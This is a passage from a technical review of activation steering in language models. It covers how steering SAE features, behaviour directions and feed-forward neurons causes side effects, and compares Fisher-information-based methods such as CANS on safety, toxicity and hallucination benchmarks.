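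The kind of damage did depend on the direction, however. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed three related features together, for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. The model kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". To compare this fairly with a single feature, one has to allow for the length of the combined push. The three directions have cosines of −0.02, 0.24 and 0.11 with one another, so the sum of three unit vectors has length

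$$\sqrt{3 + 2(-0.02 + 0.24 + 0.11)} \approx 1.91$$

A joint push of 500 therefore moves the residual stream about as far as a single push of 1,000, so the table compares edits of roughly equal length.

| Edit | Answers with placeholder codes |
|---|---|
| Three related features together | 7 of 72 |
| Philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five sets of three unrelated features | 0 of 360 |

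The codes are therefore specific to these three features. The numbers are small, and answers to the same prompt aren't independent, but the gap is just as wide on the recipe prompt alone, at 4 of 12 against 2 of 400. The unrelated sets caused other failures, such as looping, in 8% to 54% of answers, compared with 4% for the related set. In Gemma-2-2B-it, by contrast, the direction of the push also affected the amount of damage. Pushing three related features together ruined 58% of answers to everyday requests, while random pushes of the same length ruined 1.7%.

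Common checks for broken text miss much of this. Many studies check only for very short answers or the same word several times in a row. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found edits that made the model repeat whole phrases, reducing the variety of words to about a third of normal, yet these checks flagged no broken answers. Scoring the steered text with the unedited model can also miss this repetition, because a phrase that has already appeared a few times is easy for any model to predict.

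An edit can also pass every fluency test and still have an obvious side effect. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same researchers amplified a feature that activates on encyclopaedic text about what AI can do. The answers stayed as varied as usual, and 83% contained no repeated phrases. But 50% to 80% of the answers to everyday requests, such as the soup recipe, contained the feature's vocabulary.

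## Predicting the side effects of a feature before steering it

Researchers usually learn whether a feature steers without side effects by testing it on many prompts, and a single SAE can have tens of thousands of features. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tested whether properties that are easier to measure, such as how often a feature fires and how close its direction is to those of other features, can predict its side effects.

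The test covers 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, Duan took 48-token Wikipedia passages and added the feature's direction to the residual stream at the last token, with a strength of 1. Some passages activated the feature strongly, some barely or not at all, and some were random. Duan then compared the logits, and the SAE features one to four layers later, with those of the unedited model.

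### Stability and collateral change

Stability measures whether the edit pushes the output the same way in every passage. If $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in all the logits on passage $i$ and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average change over $n$ passages, then

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \cos\big(\Delta\ell_i,\ \overline{\Delta\ell}\big)$$

If the changes have similar lengths, $S^2$ is roughly the average cosine between pairs of changes, which is the consistency score that Hoang and colleagues used. A stability of 0.61 therefore corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.37 between the changes on two passages. A second version takes the absolute value of each cosine, so a feature that pushes the output in exactly opposite directions on different passages still scores high.

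Collateral change is the number of later features, from a fixed set of frequently active ones, whose activation moves by more than 0.05. Larger edits move more features, so Duan also divides this number by the average length of the logit change to get the collateral change per effect. For a feature that moves 12 later features and changes the logits by an average of 3.5, this ratio is 3.4.

Neither version separates side effects from the intended effect. Steering with a feature for weddings should change later features for brides and ceremonies, but both versions count those changes as side effects. The divisor is also imperfect because it includes any shift shared by all logits, and such a shift doesn't change the probabilities.

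### Why a push spills over

For a small push, one can estimate the change in a later feature from a single dot product. Let $u_j(h)$ be the activation of later feature $j$ when the residual stream at the edited layer is $h$, and let $g_j(h)$ be its gradient, the direction in which moving $h$ raises $u_j$ fastest. Adding $\alpha$ times the direction $d_f$ gives

$$\Delta u_j = u_j(h + \alpha d_f) - u_j(h) \approx \alpha\, g_j(h)\cdot d_f$$

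The change in a later feature is approximately the strength of the push times the overlap between the steered direction and that feature's sensitivity. The same approximation holds for each logit. Because the gradients depend on $h$, the same push can raise a token's logit in one passage and lower it in another. A low stability score indicates this kind of inconsistency.

Superposition makes features' directions overlap, and steering a feature should have more side effects when its direction overlaps with many others. Suppose that $d_f$ has length 1 and a cosine of $c$ with a neighbouring feature's direction, and that a later feature depends on the neighbour, so its gradient points along the neighbour's direction with length $s$. Adding $\alpha d_f$ then changes that later feature by about $\alpha s c$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $s = 0.2$, the change exceeds Duan's threshold of 0.05 for every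 neighbour with a cosine above 0.25. Steering a feature with twelve such neighbours would therefore change twelve later features by more than the threshold.

The directions in these SAEs are much closer together than random directions would be. In the GPT-2 Small SAE, which has 24,576 directions, the average cosine between a sampled feature and its nearest neighbours is 0.39. If the directions were random, the cosine with even the nearest neighbour would be only about 0.15.

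There is some evidence that overlap matters for performance. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) measures the average unintended shift along other directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and finds a correlation below −0.9 between this shift and accuracy on six benchmarks. But stronger steering would increase the shift and reduce accuracy anyway, so the correlation doesn't prove that overlap causes the loss.

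The approximation fails for large pushes because they can switch on SAE features that were well below their firing threshold and so had a gradient of zero.

### No single predictor works everywhere

Duan fitted a linear model that predicts each measure from a feature's geometry, its firing pattern, the features that fire alongside it, and the direct effect of its direction on the logits. Its inputs did not include how strongly the feature normally activates. The table gives rank correlations between the model's predictions and the measured values for features not used to fit it. A rank correlation is 1 if the two orderings match and 0 if they are unrelated.

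| Model | Stability, from firing frequency alone | Stability, from all these predictors | Collateral count, from firing frequency alone | Collateral count, from all these predictors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.12 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.09 | 0.59 | −0.05 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.63 |

For normally distributed values, a rank correlation of 0.6 means that about 71% of pairs are in the right order, compared with 50% by guessing. Side effects are therefore partly predictable in all four models, but the useful predictors differ between models.

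In GPT-2 Small, crowding was the best single predictor of collateral change, with a correlation of 0.47, consistent with the overlap argument. In Pythia-70M, crowded features were less stable, but geometry barely predicted collateral change (0.09 for all the geometric predictors together). The size of the direction's direct effect on the logits was the best predictor in both Pythia-70M and Llama. In Gemma, the best predictor of stability was the length of the vector that the SAE uses to detect the feature.

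Llama's results partly reflect differences in edit size. Its SAE directions vary in length, unlike those of the other three models, so a strength of 1 makes a larger edit along some directions than others. A direction's length had a correlation of 0.73 with the size of the logit change. Edit size doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the linear model also predicted collateral change per effect, with a correlation of 0.47.

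Crowding can also make steering easier. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong a push on refusal-related features was needed to make a model refuse 10 percentage points more prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, crowded features needed weaker pushes, with a correlation of −0.55 between crowding and the required strength. Their neighbours also pointed more towards refusal, so pushing one feature engaged others that promoted refusal. The relationship was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, and in Qwen3-8B there was none among the features that responded at all.

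A crowded feature may therefore cause more side effects per unit of steering strength but need less strength to produce the intended change. It is still unknown whether crowded or less crowded features cause fewer side effects for the same intended change, because Duan steered every feature with the same strength and Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects.

### Choosing features for new text

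In a more practical test, Duan checked whether the predictions help someone choose a feature. Duan trained the linear model on some features, ranked the others by predicted cleanliness, and steered with the best and worst 25 to 32 on new passages. The two groups had similar predicted effect sizes. Stability here refers to the version with absolute values.

| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral per effect, predicted clean | Collateral per effect, predicted messy |
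|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

In GPT-2 Small, the predicted-clean features did better on both measures, although the difference in collateral change is not statistically significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Pythia, only the difference in stability is significant. In Gemma and Llama, only the difference in collateral change is significant.

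The 26% reduction in Llama looks useful, but the 4% reduction in Gemma does not, particularly since randomly chosen Gemma features scored 0.434, almost the same as the predicted-clean ones. Even the predicted-clean Gemma features had little consistent effect. Their stability with signed cosines was 0.10, which corresponds to an average cosine between passages of about 0.01.

The benefit also depends on the SAE. When Duan repeated the Llama test with an SAE four times as large, the linear model still predicted both measures well, but the features it picked were no longer significantly better on either.

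A bigger problem is that these pushes are tiny. In Gemma-2-2B, the edit changed the next-token distribution by about 0.001 nats. Researchers who steered the same layer of that model towards writing about London got their best results with a push 100 times as long, applied at every token. In GPT-2 Small, doubling the strength to 2 made the difference in collateral change non-significant, though the difference in stability remained. The overlap argument may explain this, because doubling the push halves the cosine needed to cross the threshold, so even isolated features start to move many others. Duan's predictions may therefore be of little use at the strengths people steer with.

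### Building a vector from its measured effects

The London experiment comes from Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*. Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering, measures the effects of many vectors and uses the results to construct a better one, instead of looking for a feature that already steers cleanly.

To measure a vector's effect, they generated 896 short texts with the vector added and others without it, ran all the texts back through the model, and recorded the difference in each SAE feature's average activation between the two sets. This method reflects what the model writes at full steering strength, whereas Duan's measures the immediate response to a small intervention.

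The measurements include two more features whose effects don't match their labels. One feature in Gemma-2-2B fires on the names of months, but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. It fires only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. Another fires on the word "say" and makes the model more likely to write "hello".

The method then has three steps:

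1. Measure the effects of 50,000 vectors, scaling each one so that it raises the model's loss by 0.5.
2. Fit a linear map, $\hat{y} = xM + b$, that predicts the change in all 16,384 features from a vector $x$ of length 1.
3. To target feature $j$, take column $M_j$ of the map and compute

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}$$

$M_j$ is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature $j$, with no explicit penalty for effects on other features. The scaling in the first step limits these side effects indirectly. Suppose two vectors raise a wedding feature equally per unit of strength, but one also disrupts much else, so it reaches the loss limit at a strength of 20 while the other reaches it at 80. The less disruptive vector then has four times the measured effect on the wedding feature. Because the map takes both as vectors of length 1, it is fitted to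 predict a larger effect for the less disruptive one.

The term $b$ is the change the map predicts for every vector, such as less activity in a feature that fires on repeated text. Subtracting $Mb$ counteracts these shared changes. On its own, this correction raised the coherence score of the text, but at a strength of 100 it also put a proper noun into almost every sample. Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the proper nouns may have skewed the coherence scores, which a language model assigned.

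Solving instead for the vector whose predicted effects come closest to changing only feature $j$ worked much worse, with an average score of 0.12 against 0.36. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 numbers, so no vector can control 16,384 features independently. Trying to cancel every unwanted effect probably also magnifies errors in the map.

The scores come from nine topics, including weddings, anger and London. GPT-4o-mini rated the text for relevance to the topic and for coherence, and the final score is the product of the two ratings at the best steering strength. In Gemma-2-2B, SAE-Targeted Steering averaged 0.36, compared with 0.13 for the feature's own direction and 0.22 for the average difference between activations on contrasting prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, its lead was smaller: it averaged 0.34, compared with 0.22 for the feature's own direction and 0.25 for the contrasting-prompts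 method, which scored highest on four topics.

These results show a better balance between steering and coherence, but not that the side effects are small. At high strengths, the London vector produced text almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions. Chalnev and colleagues did not test the vectors on prompts where the topic would be unwelcome.

Later methods build on this idea. *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions* (2025) uses the same kind of map to target several features at once. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) adds features to a steering vector one at a time and rejects any that would move the predicted firing rates too far from those on reference text.

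### Sixty-seven behaviours

SAE features are convenient for counting side effects, but users care more about behaviour. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes 66 others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours include empathy, giving examples, asking for clarification and refusing borderline requests.

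For each behaviour, they took about 50 pairs of prompts, one encouraging the behaviour and one suppressing it, and averaged the difference in activations between them. They added the resulting direction at every token, at five strengths within a range that kept the text from degenerating. Another language model scored each answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. They measured the side effect on a behaviour as the slope of its score against the steering strength, averaged over 96 prompts.

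Steering worked as intended for 47 to 52 behaviours, depending on the model. Steering each of these significantly changed 22 to 33 others on average, so 33% to 50% of the tested pairs were coupled. The median significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of strengths. The largest change in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model offer more unrequested suggestions.

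One pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variance in these effects. In text written without steering, the strongest pattern among the same 67 scores explains only 9% to 10%. The couplings therefore mostly don't reproduce correlations already present in the model's unsteered answers.

Pushing along random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the couplings depend on the specific directions and not just on disturbing the model, although the control covers only six measurements with one random seed. Random pushes did far more damage in the Qwen3-1.7B experiments by Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, but those pushes were longer than the residual stream vector itself. Ong and colleagues normally used pushes of at most a tenth of that vector's average length in the two Gemma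 models. Behaviour scores may also fail to reflect the loss of word variety that the Qwen3 experiments measured.

For many pairs of behaviours, steering towards the first affects the second differently from how steering towards the second affects the first. Among pairs where both effects are significant, 18% to 26% have effects with opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness makes the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough.

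An ideal edit only filters the model's own answers, so it could not produce a pair of effects with opposite signs. If thorough answers disclose uncertainty more often than average, answers that disclose uncertainty must also be thorough more often than average. At least one effect in each opposite-signed pair must therefore be a side effect in the strict sense.

The asymmetry also limits how well cosine similarity can predict the couplings, because the similarity between two directions is the same in either order. Cosine similarity explained 1% to 19% of the variation in the couplings, depending on the model, and the best of several adjusted versions explained at most 23%. Similarity to the refusal direction did not identify the directions that affected refusal.

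Side effects can be asymmetric in the local linear account, because it compares a steering direction with the sensitivity of the other behaviour's score instead of with another steering direction. Suppose two behaviours have steering directions $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0.6, 0.8)$, and their scores have sensitivities $g_A = (1, -1)$ and $g_B = (0.5, 0.5)$. Steering A changes B's score by $v_A \cdot g_B = 0.5$, while steering B changes A's score by $v_B \cdot g_A = -0.2$. The cosine between the two directions is 0.6, which does not predict the negative effect.

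Ong and colleagues used this idea to forecast side effects from unsteered text. They fitted one linear map from the steered layer to a later layer and, for each behaviour, a linear probe that predicts its score from the later layer. To forecast a steering direction's effect on a behaviour, they passed the direction through the map and took the dot product of the result with that behaviour's probe. For new steering directions, the forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured effects, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Repeated measurements would correlate with each other at an estimated 0.83 to 0.91, so most of the pattern remains unpredicted.

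The method predicted the correct sign for 68% to 78% of the effects it ranked in the largest tenth. Cosine similarity did so for 66% to 75% of its own top tenth, and the difference was not statistically significant. The best predictor of a side effect's size was how easily steering moves the affected behaviour in general, which one can learn only by steering.

### From whole directions to a few units

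The share of coupled behaviours doesn't carry over to edits of a few neurons or one feature. Each of the 67 directions is an average difference between prompts, so it probably combines many features, including some that merely tend to accompany the behaviour. Editing one feature could have more or fewer side effects.

The arithmetic does carry over, because every edit adds some vector to the residual stream. If an edit at one layer changes the activation of each neuron $k$ from $a_k$ to $a_k'$, and $v_k$ is the neuron's output vector, then for small changes a later quantity with sensitivity $g$ moves by

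$$\Delta u \approx \sum_k (a_k' - a_k)\, g \cdot v_k$$

One neuron whose output vector overlaps strongly with $g$ can have a larger effect than a hundred others, and two neurons whose overlaps have opposite signs can cancel each other out.

Overlap also helps explain why a random control can understate the effects of a chosen edit of the same size. In a residual stream of 2,304 numbers, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given sensitivity. Training shapes neurons' output vectors to affect later layers, so their overlaps can be much larger.

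The sum is reliable only while the edit is too small to change the sensitivities, so it would fail to predict a collapse like the one Qin and colleagues caused by zeroing four critical units together.

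## Choosing edits by how little they change the output distribution

Forecasts of a feature's side effects have been only moderately accurate. A more direct approach is to limit how far an edit may shift the output distribution, then find the most useful edit within that limit. Wu and colleagues do this with Capability-Preserving Neuron Steering (CANS). CANS adjusts every feed-forward neuron in the model but usually does less damage than methods that edit far fewer.

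### A benefit and a cost for each neuron

CANS multiplies the activation of each feed-forward neuron $j$ by a factor $\alpha_j$. A factor of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, so $\Delta\alpha_j = \alpha_j - 1$ is the size of the edit. Unlike clamping, scaling can't activate a neuron whose activation is zero.

To estimate the benefit, Wu and colleagues collect responses in which the unedited model shows the behaviour and mark the words that express it, such as the start of a refusal or a toxic phrase. The gradient $g_j$ is the rate at which the log-probability of those words moves in the desired direction as $\alpha_j$ increases. For a small edit, the total benefit is about $\sum_j g_j\,\Delta\alpha_j$.

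The measure of how much an edit changes the output distribution is the KL divergence on general text, with the unedited model as $P$. The unedited model reads the opening of a Wikipedia passage from the WikiText-2 dataset and writes four continuations of up to 64 tokens each. Wu and colleagues compare the probabilities that the unedited and edited models give to whole continuations, so their figures are in nats per continuation, not per token.

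### Why small edits cost little

Let $p(y)$ be the probability of a continuation $y$ under the unedited model and $p_\alpha(y)$ its probability under the edited one. The divergence is

$$K = \sum_y p(y)\,\big[\ln p(y) - \ln p_\alpha(y)\big]$$

Let $s_j(y)$ be the derivative of $\ln p_\alpha(y)$ with respect to $\alpha_j$, taken at the unedited model. The first-order part of $K$ is minus the sum of $\Delta\alpha_j$ times the average of $s_j(y)$. That average is

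$$\sum_y p(y)\,s_j(y) = \sum_y \frac{\partial p_\alpha(y)}{\partial \alpha_j} = \frac{\partial}{\partial \alpha_j}\sum_y p_\alpha(y) = 0$$

because the probabilities always sum to 1. An edit that makes some continuations more probable must make others less probable, and to first order the two changes cancel. This leaves the second-order part:

$$K \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta\alpha^{\top} F\,\Delta\alpha, \qquad F_{jk} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[s_j(y)\,s_k(y)\big]$$

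$F$ is called the Fisher information matrix. The KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the edit's size, so small edits change the output distribution disproportionately little. Shifting the probabilities of two options from 50–50 to 51–49 gives a divergence of 0.0002 nats, while shifting them to 60–40 gives 0.0204 nats, about a hundred times as much for ten times the shift.

The formula depends on each edited neuron's entry $F_{jj}$, the average squared effect of scaling that neuron on the log-probability of a continuation. The number of edited neurons doesn't appear in the formula. The entry is large if the neuron is active on general text and strongly affects later layers, and close to zero if the neuron is nearly inactive on such text.

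*Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same penalty for vectors added just before the model computes its logits. The penalty is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. For example, raising the logit of one of two equally likely tokens by 0.2 gives a variance of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.005 nats, and shifts the odds from 50–50 to about 55–45. The paper puts the edited model first in the divergence, but the order makes no difference for small edits.

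### Spending a fixed budget

The full matrix has an entry for every pair of neurons, which would be more than 120 billion entries for Qwen3-4B. Wu and colleagues keep only the diagonal, $F_j = F_{jj}$, and add a small constant to each entry so that neurons with almost no estimated cost don't receive enormous edits. They then maximise the benefit for a budget $\epsilon$:

$$\max_{\Delta\alpha} \sum_j g_j\,\Delta\alpha_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac12 \sum_j F_j\,\Delta\alpha_j^2 \le \epsilon$$

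The solution has a closed form:

$$\Delta\alpha_j = \sqrt{\frac{2\epsilon}{\sum_k g_k^2/F_k}}\;\frac{g_j}{F_j}$$

Each neuron's factor changes in proportion to its benefit, $g$, divided by $F$, which measures how strongly changing that factor shifts the output distribution. For example, two neurons might have equal benefits, $g = (1, 1)$, but $F = (1, 100)$. Every edit below shifts the output distribution by the maximum allowed, 0.005 nats.

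| Edit | $\Delta\alpha_1$ | $\Delta\alpha_2$ | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.0995 | 0.0010 | 0.1005 |
| Both scaled equally | 0.00995 | 0.00995 | 0.0199 |
| First neuron only | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Second neuron only | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The optimal edit achieves about five times as much as equal scaling. Editing one neuron is either almost as good as the optimal edit or the worst choice in the table, depending on the neuron.

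The formula also shows why CANS edits every neuron. The largest possible benefit is $\sqrt{2\epsilon \sum_j g_j^2/F_j}$, and every neuron with a non-zero gradient adds to the sum. With 100 neurons like the first one, the same budget allows a change of 0.01 in each, for a total benefit of 1, ten times what one neuron can provide. As with halving two neurons instead of zeroing one, many small changes alter the output distribution less than one large change with the same benefit, provided the neurons don't interact.

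The formula sometimes produces extreme factors, up to 42 away from 1. For safety and toxicity, Wu and colleagues therefore limit the factors to between 0.25 and 1.75, which affects at most 0.35% of neurons. They apply no limit for hallucination. A developer can store the factors in the model's weights, as with AurA, which damps each neuron according to how well it detects toxic text.

### The same number of neurons, different damage

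To test whether KL divergence reflects a loss of general capability, Wu and colleagues ranked the neurons of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by their Fisher cost. They took sets of 8,000 neurons, each about 1.7% of the total, from different parts of the ranking and doubled the activations of one set at a time. The model tended to lose more general capability when the edit produced a higher KL divergence. Every edit changed the same number of neurons by the same factor, so neither the number nor the factor can explain the differences in capability loss.

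In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide a second example, with divergences per token. They look for neurons that support one kind of task, such as writing Python code or solving maths problems. They score a neuron highly if its output consistently points in the same direction as its layer's total output on text from that task. They set the five highest-scoring feed-forward neurons in each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers to zero, 180 neurons in all.

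In a second version, they first excluded neurons that also scored highly on WikiText-2, then zeroed the top 1% of each layer, or about 3,500 neurons. The table gives the KL divergence in nats per token.

| Neurons zeroed | Code | Maths | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 selected for code | 1.40 | 1.12 | 2.45 |
| 180 selected for maths | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| About 3,500 selected for code, shared neurons excluded | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
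| About 3,500 selected for maths, shared neurons excluded | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

Zeroing the 180 code neurons disturbed Wikipedia text more than it disturbed code, and seven times as much as zeroing the 180 maths neurons did. When Wang, Liu and colleagues excluded the shared neurons, they could zero about 19 times as many neurons while disturbing Wikipedia text about a hundredth as much. Their filter is a cruder version of the penalty in CANS, because it either excludes a neuron or ignores that neuron's effect on general text.

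The experiment also shows that KL divergence can be a poor guide to test scores. With the 180 code neurons zeroed, the model solved none of the programming problems in HumanEval+, down from 83.5%. But its accuracy on maths problems fell only from 94.4% to 92.8%, despite a large divergence of 1.12 nats per token on maths text. The accuracy tests used the model's own answers to prompts, so differences in the text may explain part of this gap. Still, the correlation Wu and colleagues found between divergence and lost capability doesn't hold for every edit.

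### Safety, toxicity and hallucination

Wu and colleagues compared CANS with other methods on three unwanted behaviours. For safety, they measured the share of 400 harmful requests that the model complied with. For toxicity, they measured the share of 600 prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. For hallucination, they measured the share of 400 TruthfulQA questions that the model answered falsely. They measured general capability by the average score on tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following.

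Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) use another method in *H-Neurons*. They asked models each trivia question ten times and kept the questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. They then trained a classifier to recognise wrong answers from how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output, with a penalty that gives most neurons a weight of zero. The neurons with positive weights, usually fewer than 0.1% of the total, are the "hallucination-associated" neurons. Turning them down generally made the models less willing to accept false premises or follow harmful instructions.

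Each cell in the table below gives the rate of unwanted behaviour followed by general capability, both in percent. The gradient-only method picks the 1,000 or 8,000 neurons with the largest benefits and scales them all by the same amount, ignoring how much this changes the output distribution.

| Behaviour and model | No edit | AurA | H-Neurons | Gradient only | CANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 14.0 / 68.9 | 0.0 / 12.3 | 8.3 / 63.6 | 1.3 / 60.3 | 1.0 / 65.3 |
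| Safety, Qwen3-4B | 15.5 / 74.5 | 0.0 / 13.9 | 16.8 / 74.3 | 1.5 / 71.6 | 1.8 / 73.4 |
| Toxicity, Llama-2-7B | 37.3 / 36.5 | 21.5 / 35.2 | 32.3 / 34.9 | 17.0 / 36.2 | 16.5 / 37.9 |
| Toxicity, Qwen3-4B | 19.2 / 74.5 | 10.8 / 73.0 | 16.8 / 75.3 | 4.3 / 72.8 | 1.0 / 75.0 |
| Hallucination, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.8 / 73.1 | 17.0 / 72.5 | 0.3 / 55.7 | 3.3 / 68.8 | 0.8 / 73.0 |
| Hallucination, Qwen3-4B | 32.5 / 74.8 | 31.0 / 72.4 | 28.5 / 74.1 | 30.0 / 74.4 | 29.8 / 74.9 |

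CANS has the best overall balance in this table, but it still lowered Llama-3's capability by 3.6 points on the safety task. None of the methods reduced hallucination much in Qwen3.

AurA's perfect safety scores mean little, because a model this badly damaged can't follow a harmful request. Its capability fell to 12–14%, and random guessing on the knowledge test alone would contribute about 8 points to that average. Suau and colleagues designed AurA to reduce toxicity, and on that task it damaged the model far less. The small capability loss on Llama-2 also depends on the text used to score the neurons. When Wu and colleagues used the original Wikipedia comments instead of their own examples, toxicity was almost the same, at 21.7%, but capability was 37.5%, one point higher than without the edit.

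The table shows each editing method at the setting with the least unwanted behaviour, which can make its losses look worse than necessary. A milder setting for H-Neurons, halving the neurons in Llama-3.1 instead of zeroing them, gave 6.8% false answers and a capability of 68.4%, still worse than CANS on both measures. Gao and colleagues themselves warned that simply suppressing these neurons isn't enough to reduce hallucination and keep the model useful.

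*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search for hallucination neurons on Gemma 3 4B and found nine. Zeroing them lowered accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, so neurons that help predict wrong answers seem to contribute to right ones too. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) found that the neurons that predict hallucination differ between fields of knowledge, so the label "hallucination neuron" may be too broad.

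Wu and colleagues' hallucination scores for Llama-3.1 count false answers, so they don't separate correct answers from evasive ones. A model that always said "I don't know" would score close to zero, and "I don't know" is one of the example answers that CANS learned to make more probable. Some of the drop from 17.8% to 0.8% could therefore come from the model declining to answer, which would itself be a side effect.

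### Does containment require sparsity?

The Llama-3.1 hallucination results are the clearest evidence against relying on sparsity to limit side effects. H-Neurons zeroed 68 neurons, or 0.015% of the total, and reduced capability by 17.4 points, whereas CANS could adjust all 458,752 feed-forward neurons and reduced it by only 0.06. CANS is sparse in a looser sense, since most of its adjustments are small, but the number of neurons edited does not predict the capability loss.

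AurA's results on safety show that editing many neurons doesn't make an edit safe either. An edit can have small side effects whether it involves few neurons or many, as long as it avoids changes that strongly affect the model's output on unrelated text.

The comparison doesn't show how much of CANS's advantage comes from its cost estimates. The gradient-only method doesn't use cost estimates, but it also edits fewer neurons and scales them all by the same factor. A better control would scale every neuron in proportion to its benefit and treat them all as equally costly.

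Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, ran a control of this kind for edits to the residual stream. They calculate the cost of moving the residual stream at one layer as

$$D \approx \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} J^{\top} H J\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the vector they add, $J$ describes how the remaining layers transform a small change, and $H$ is the Fisher matrix at the output. They look for the cheapest vector that produces a given change in a concept, such as making the model write "runs" instead of "run". Then they measure the KL divergence over all the tokens that don't belong to the concept, after renormalising their probabilities to sum to 1.

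A control version used the same procedure but penalized changes in every direction equally. Both versions had to reach the same probability of the target verb form. Measured by KL divergence, the control typically changed the distribution over unrelated tokens 1.3 times as much as the original version in GPT-2 Small, 1.8 times as much in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 times as much in Qwen3-8B. The figures for the two larger models cover early and middle layers. About three quarters of the way through those models, the difference was no longer significant.

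This is good evidence that choosing edits by their estimated effect on the output distribution reduces side effects, because the intended change is the same in both versions. However, the experiment covers only three kinds of verb ending and measures only the next token, so it can't show how side effects build up over a longer text.

### Where the cost estimate can fail

Keeping only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix ignores interactions between neurons. Suppose two neurons have the same effect on every continuation, so all four entries of their matrix are 1. Changing both scaling factors by 0.1 gives a second-order KL divergence of $\tfrac12(0.1+0.1)^2 = 0.02$ nats, but the diagonal gives only 0.01. With 100 such neurons, the diagonal estimate is a hundred times too low, and spreading an edit over them doesn't reduce the divergence compared with making the whole edit to one.

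Correlated neurons are common. Cavus and colleagues examined 22 hallucination neurons selected across three datasets, and 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one other neuron. These correlations are between the neurons' contributions to their layers, not their effects on the output, but they give reason to suspect that many neurons can substitute for each other.

Wu and colleagues tested the approximation by halving sets of 8,000 neurons, and nearly all the predicted divergences were within 20% of the measured ones. The interactions in those sets must have been small or mostly cancelled out. The approximation may be less accurate for the optimal edit, which moves hundreds of thousands of neurons in directions that favour the same marked words, so their effects are more likely to add up. The diagonal also can't predict a collapse that happens when several critical neurons are removed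 together but not when any one of them is removed alone. Even the full matrix probably couldn't predict it, since it covers only pairs.

The estimate is also local, meaning it describes small changes around the original model. Entesari and colleagues note that their version has no accuracy guarantee for large edits, and that the true divergence can be higher or lower than the estimate. A budget on the estimate therefore doesn't guarantee a limit on the actual KL divergence.

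For safety in Qwen3-4B, Wu and colleagues raised the divergence budget from about 0.021 to 1.67 nats per continuation. The share of successful attacks fell from 10% to 1.75%, and capability fell by only 0.7 points. If the true divergence were 1.67 nats, a continuation from the original model would typically be about a fifth as probable under the edited one. As a simple safeguard, Wu and colleagues measure the divergence after the edit.

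The most practical limitation is that choosing edits by this estimate protects the output distribution only on text like the passages used to calculate it. An average can also hide a neuron that matters greatly on a few rare texts. When Wang, Liu and colleagues zeroed the 3,500 code neurons, accuracy on HumanEval+ fell from 83.5% to 1.2%, but the divergence on WikiText-2 was only 0.02 nats per token. They meant to damage the model's coding, but an edit with another purpose could do the same by accident and still look harmless on Wikipedia text.

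Wu and colleagues partly address this by recalculating how much each edit changes the output distribution on a set of instructions and responses. The results were similar, and the Wikipedia version was sometimes better. But their capability tests don't include programming, so the tests would probably have missed this kind of damage. A developer who cares about code, dialogue or other languages can include them in the reference text, which requires more computation but no change to the method.

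## Comparing the side effects of 23 steering methods in one benchmark

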